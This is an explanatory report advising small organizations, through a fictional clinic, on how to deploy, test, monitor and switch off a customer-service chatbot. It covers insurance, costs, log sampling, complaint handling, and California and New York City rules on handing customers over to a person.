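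An insurer that pays for underperformance must first test the assistant to establish how well it performs. The clinic then needs records of later replies to prove a decline. Three wrong answers in a sample of 20 would prove little, because an assistant that is still 95% accurate would get three or more wrong in about 8% of such samples. Fifteen wrong answers in 100 would be convincing. Before buying a policy, the clinic should ask how many replies the insurer will test, who will judge them and how large a decline triggers payment.

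### Will insurers enforce good practice?

Insurers have made other technologies safer. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, and US fire insurers helped fund the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. An insurer that had to pay for chatbots' false answers could demand tests, conversation logs and notice of changes, and charge organizations more if they didn't provide them.

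This only works if deployers buy the insurance. "Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies," Erin Kenneally says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company has a commercial interest in the subject, since it wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks. But *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover. There seems to be no survey of what small organizations buy, but they are probably less likely than large companies to have a specialist policy.

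Insurers can also exclude the risk, which is cheaper than inspection. If the clinic has a 1% chance each year of losing $20,000, its expected loss is $200 a year. An insurer cannot spend a day testing the clinic's assistant for a premium of a few hundred dollars, so it would more likely send a questionnaire. Lyons adds that insurers have little history of AI losses to base prices on, and that one fault can produce thousands of claims at once.

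Cyber insurance is a more hopeful precedent. Lyons recalls that insurers first excluded hacking losses from ordinary policies, and a large market for separate cyber cover then developed. If AI insurance follows the same course, a standard policy for small deployers may eventually appear.

Insurers are more likely to influence vendors than to influence clinics, because one set of tests on a vendor's product could serve thousands of clients. But a vendor whose liability is capped at $3,000 per client has little to insure, so its insurer has little reason to pay for those tests. Insurers would have more reason to pay if vendors accepted higher caps.

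## A workable plan for a small organization

An organization that will probably bear most of the loss from a false answer should let the assistant compose replies only where a false answer would do little harm. It doesn't need AI staff for this, but it does need someone who knows the organization's rules and has time to check the assistant. For the fictional clinic, this might take 40 hours before the full launch and nine hours a month afterwards.

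### Sorting the questions

The practice manager could start with 200 recent messages from patients and note how much harm a wrong answer to each could do and how many different ways patients ask the same question. The manager could then use the potential harm to decide whether the model may write the reply, and the variety of wording to decide whether a button or keyword is enough to recognize the question.

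| Harm from a wrong answer | Patients ask in a few ways | Patients ask in many ways |
|---|---|---|
| A little wasted time | Scripted reply: opening hours, address | Generated reply: parking, what to bring |
| Lost money, or a false claim about the clinic | Scripted reply behind a button: price list, deposit amount | Approved reply that a language model selects: refunds, staff qualifications |
| Damage to health, or a decision that needs judgment | A person, through a button: repeat prescriptions | A person, after a fixed emergency text if the patient mentions symptoms: illness, medicines, complaints |

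A message that fits two rows gets the stricter treatment. Someone who asks "Where do I park, and can I still get my deposit back?" should therefore get the approved reply about deposits, even if the parking question has to wait.

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from a Singapore project on testing AI applications, notes that people tolerate fewer errors in a clinical application than in a customer service chatbot. The clinic's assistant is partly each, so the manager should set a separate standard for each kind of question.

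Sending every risky question to a person is safe but expensive. If staff time costs $60 an hour, a five-minute referral costs $5, and referring 150 deposit questions a month costs $750. If the assistant wrote those replies instead, and 2% of them contained a false promise worth $50, the promises would cost only $150 a month. But an approved reply that takes two hours to write costs $120 once, and it cannot offer a refund the clinic does not give. This calculation doesn't work for questions about chest pain, because there is no sensible price for an error.

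Another reason to send disputes about money to a person is that the customer often needs someone with the authority to reverse a charge. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, cites a 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes.

### What the switch costs

Suppose the sorting shows that the model can safely write the replies in 600 of the clinic's 1,500 monthly conversations, approved replies and fixed flows can handle another 750, and the remaining 150 need a person. The hours below are rough guesses, with all staff time at $60 an hour.

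| Step before full launch | Who does it | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 200 messages | Practice manager | 4 | $240 |
| Write and approve 30 replies | Practice manager and a clinician | 8 | $480 |
| Correct web pages and delete old documents | Receptionist | 3 | $180 |
| Agree on change notices and access to logs with the vendor | Practice manager | 3 | $180 |
| Write 60 test questions and grade 300 replies | Practice manager and a clinician | 14 | $840 |
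| Launch in stages and read the conversations | Practice manager | 8 | $480 |
| Total | | 40 | $2,400 |

After launch, the manager spends a little over nine hours a month reading conversations, rerunning some test questions and updating replies. Reception spends another 12.5 hours on the 150 handovers.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the clinic would do otherwise. If a scripted bot sent 25% of conversations to reception, those 375 handovers would take about 31 hours a month. The new assistant would save about 19 of those hours, but checks would take nine. The clinic would recover the 40 hours in a little over four months, or later if the new assistant has a higher subscription fee.

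A shop with 150 conversations a month would lose time by switching. It would save about two hours of handovers but spend more than seven on checks, because most of them take as long as they do at the clinic. On these assumptions, an organization breaks even at around 650 conversations a month. The shop might still switch to help customers who would otherwise give up, but if it only wants to save time, it should keep a scripted menu with a contact form.

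The clinic can skip much of what specialists do, such as comparing language models, translating its rules into formal logic, forecasting rare failures and running statistical tests for changes in the model. It also has little reason to spend time on customers who try to trick the assistant, as long as the assistant can't issue refunds and fixed texts cover everything about money. But even for a trial week, it needs the test questions about symptoms, the logs and a way for customers to reach a person.

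### Launching in stages

A staged launch limits how many patients encounter a fault before the manager finds it. In the first week, only staff use the assistant, and the manager reads all 50 or so conversations. For the next two weeks, one visitor in ten sees it, and the manager reads all 75 or so of their conversations. If none of those 75 contains an error, the failure rate is probably below 4%, by the rule of three. For another two weeks, half of all visitors see the assistant. The manager reads a random 100 of those 375 or so conversations, plus any others that mention symptoms.

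If the clinic's dashboard can't show the assistant to only some visitors, the clinic can switch it on for a few hours a week instead, preferably while reception is open so that someone can take over.

The manager should write down beforehand what would stop the launch, because after weeks of work it is tempting to excuse a bad reply. One wrong answer about an urgent symptom should be enough to stop it. A false promise of a refund might send the assistant back to the previous stage. A clumsy sentence about parking can be fixed in the next update.

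One named person needs the authority to turn the assistant off without asking the vendor or calling a meeting, and a second person needs the same authority when the first is away. Both should be able to turn it off from a phone and should try this before launch, partly to see what patients get when the assistant is off. The clinic has about 50 conversations a day, so if someone notices a fault at 6 pm on Friday and nobody acts until 8 am on Monday, about 130 more conversations will take place.

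New York City left its MyCity chatbot online for almost two years after reporters showed that it misstated the law. Near the end, according to The Markup, visitors had to accept the bot's limitations before they could use it. If the city had set written conditions for switching the bot off, it might have done so sooner.

### Reading the logs

If 3% of conversations are bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.97^100). If only 0.1% are bad, the chance is about 10% (1 − 0.999^100).

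At the clinic, a fault that occurs in 3% of conversations affects 45 a month, and one that occurs in 0.1% affects one or two. Reading 100 conversations takes about three hours and 20 minutes and will almost certainly reveal the common fault, but the manager will probably miss the rare one. If the manager reads 100 every month for a year, the chance of finding the rare fault rises to 70%, provided the assistant doesn't change during that time. The manager can take every fifteenth conversation, which is better than choosing those that look interesting.

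To find rare faults sooner, the manager has to read the conversations where they would do the most harm. The clinic has about 60 conversations a month about symptoms or medicines, and reading all of them takes two hours. The manager should also search the logs for phrases such as "but you said" or "you promised", and count all these selected conversations separately from the random sample.

The vendor's dashboard may make the assistant look more effective than it is. Brinsa describes a measure called containment, which counts the conversations that never reach an employee. A patient who gives up after a third irrelevant answer counts as a success, just like one who got a good answer. The number of patients who come back within three days is more useful, although it misses those who never return.

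Patients will mention their health in these conversations, so the clinic should restrict access to the logs and agree with the vendor on when to delete them. That date has to leave time for complaints, which may arrive months later.

### When a patient complains

Suppose a patient writes that the assistant promised a full refund after a bereavement and that reception refuses to pay it. The manager should stop the assistant from discussing refunds, or switch it off, before finding out whether the patient is right. An hour without the assistant affects about two conversations, so a false alarm does little harm.

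Next, the manager saves the conversation and asks the vendor to save the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the name of the model before fixing anything. These records are needed because the assistant may give a different answer if someone types the patient's question again.

The manager can then correct the answer. If the assistant used an old PDF, someone deletes the file. If no document covered the question, the clinic adds an approved reply. The manager tests the correction with several new wordings of the question before letting the assistant discuss refunds again.

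The clinic should contact the patient within a few days. Paying the $50 costs less than an hour of the manager's time. For a larger sum, the clinic should contact its insurer before admitting anything, because some policies restrict what a policyholder may admit or pay. A quick repair may not settle the matter, as the cosmetic clinic in the Hamm case found.

Other patients may have received the same answer without complaining. The manager should search the logs back to the last date the refund questions passed their tests. A search for "bereavement" misses a reply that mentions "your loss", so the search should also cover words patients use, such as "died" and "funeral". If this turns up 12 patients and eight of them left contact details, the clinic writes to those eight so that any who have not yet cancelled learn the real rule in time. The clinic can reach more patients in future if the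 assistant asks for a booking reference before it discusses refunds.

### Making the handover work

A handover helps only if the person who receives it can settle the matter. Brinsa warns of a company whose customers get past the bot and reach an employee who cannot reverse a charge or contact anyone who can. At the clinic, a receptionist can explain the deposit rule, but only the practice manager can make an exception. A message about a death in the family should therefore go to the manager with the rest of the conversation, so the patient doesn't have to explain the death twice.

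Handover to a person should not depend on the model alone, because it may keep answering when it should stop. Patients need an always-visible button for reaching a person. Ordinary code can also start a handover when a message falls under a reserved subject or the patient has asked the same thing twice.

The bereaved patient wrote in the evening, when nobody was at reception. The best handover the clinic can offer at that hour is a message saying that staff will answer the next day and giving a time the clinic can keep. That may be all the patient wants. One person who commented on New York City's proposed rules had spent more than four minutes yelling at a pharmacy's automated phone system and, according to Brinsa, asked only for a voicemail inbox.

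### Handover rules in California and New York City

California has made the handover a legal duty for large companies. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the act, which the governor signed on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). New York City proposed its own rules on 20 October, as described in Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026).

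| | California's AB 1609 | New York City's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Law from 1 January 2027 | Draft with no start date yet |
| Whom it binds | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue nationwide, when they serve Californians | Any company doing business in the city |
| Route to a person | A good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or to set an appointment within one business day | A single step such as "Press 0", or an alternative such as a callback |
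| Penalties | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500, plus compensation for customers |

The clinic is far too small for the California law to apply. The law's exemption for communications about health care mentions only hospitals, so a clinic that belongs to a large chain should check whether the law applies to its owner. The 15-minute limit applies only to requests made during business hours, and not to emails, contact forms or voicemail. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer who waits an hour cannot sue under it.

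If the clinic were in New York City, the proposed rules would apply to it, since Samuel Levine, the commissioner responsible, said they would cover any company doing business there. The clinic could not avoid them by going back to a scripted bot, because they also cover phone menus, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

The New York draft would presume that a business is breaking the rules if it gives customers no way to reach a person, but the business could try to show otherwise. When staff are unavailable, the business may offer one of several alternatives, including a contact form, an email address or a callback with a stated time. The clinic's evening message would probably qualify. The draft would also require businesses to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with a machine, and to keep annual counts, such as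 how many conversations involved someone who had used the system in the previous 72 hours.

These counts leave out what happens after a handover. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* notes that the required logs record whether a customer reached a person or joined a queue, but not whether anyone then corrected the charge or returned the call. A clinic that wants to know whether its handovers work would have to record the outcomes itself.

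### Official guidance that a small firm can use

The most specific official guidance is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It is voluntary and covers five risks: invented or inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to override the assistant's safeguards. An organization first decides which risks matter and what counts as a pass, then runs the tests and assesses the results. IMDA sets no universal pass mark, because an app for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one for general enquiries.

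The clinic could do the first step in an afternoon. Biased decisions are a minor concern because the assistant makes no decisions. Leaks matter more if the assistant can look up bookings. In that case, the manager should test whether it reveals a patient's appointment to someone who gives only that patient's name.

IMDA divides the tests into output tests and component tests. Output tests check only the assistant's replies, and the manager can run them by hand. Component tests check parts such as the search method and the filters, and only the vendor can easily run those.

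The starter kit is mainly for developers, testers and compliance staff, and its ready-made tests are of limited use to the clinic. Several cover general facts, Singapore's law or harmful content, and no public test contains the clinic's refund rule. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to run the tests with free software. To test for data leaks, the user enters one access key for the assistant and another for the language model that judges the replies, then receives a grade from A to E. A practice manager could learn to do this, but it would be more efficient for the vendor to run the tests once and share the results with all its clients.

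Much of IMDA's practical experience comes from a pilot that matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. Few small organizations could afford to hire such a firm.

IMDA says its kit aligns with the 2024 generative AI profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That profile lists 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions, far more than a clinic with 12 staff could work through. A small deployer can use it mainly as a source of questions for the vendor. The Australian government's 2025 guidance on adopting AI is easier to follow. Its short version, for organizations that are just starting, covers six practices, such as deciding who is accountable and keeping people in control. A small firm could take its list of responsibilities from the Australian guidance and its test ideas from the IMDA kit.

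### Do these duties favour large firms?

Business groups argue that AI rules burden small companies most. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) presents the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a set of AI bills before the New York City Council. These bills are separate from the handover proposal. The Chamber says most small businesses in New York are concerned about complying with AI and privacy laws that differ from state to state.

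That figure shows that owners are worried, but not how much time or money they could spare, and survey evidence on that seems to be scarce. Kaya and colleagues did not question owners, but the default system prompts and broken chatbots they found on small websites are a better indication. Many owners apparently lack the time or skill for even basic upkeep.

The objection has some merit even where no law applies. Reading 100 random conversations costs the clinic about $200 a month, or 13 cents for each conversation its assistant handles. A bank that handles 1.5 million conversations a month gets the same statistical assurance from a sample of 100, for about a hundredth of a cent per conversation handled. Any rule that requires testing or record-keeping similarly costs small organizations more per conversation, unless it makes allowances for size.

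AB 1609 does so by exempting everyone below $500 million in revenue. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of business groups, welcomed the exemption for smaller businesses but warned that time limits could rush employees into mistakes and compromise data security. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the limits too rigid. Both were commenting on earlier versions of the bill. The bill's author, Rick Chavez Zbur, first wanted a five-minute limit, and Government Technology reports that lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour. The final version allows 15 minutes, or an appointment instead, which addresses much of the criticism.

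A duty to offer a person may even be easier for small firms to meet. The clinic already has a receptionist who answers the phone, while a large company that has cut its support staff might have to hire people. The yearly counts in New York's draft would be harder for the clinic, which would depend on its vendor to produce them, though vendors can spread that work over many clients. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building the handover to a person into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. A vendor paid this way earns nothing when the assistant passes a patient to reception, but the clinic no longer pays twice for the same conversation.

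Exempting small firms from every requirement would leave their customers to bear the losses. A false answer that costs a patient $50 does the same financial harm whether the clinic has 12 employees or 12,000. New York could keep the requirement that every business offer a way to reach a person, since an email address can satisfy it when staff are unavailable. It could require the yearly counts only from larger companies.
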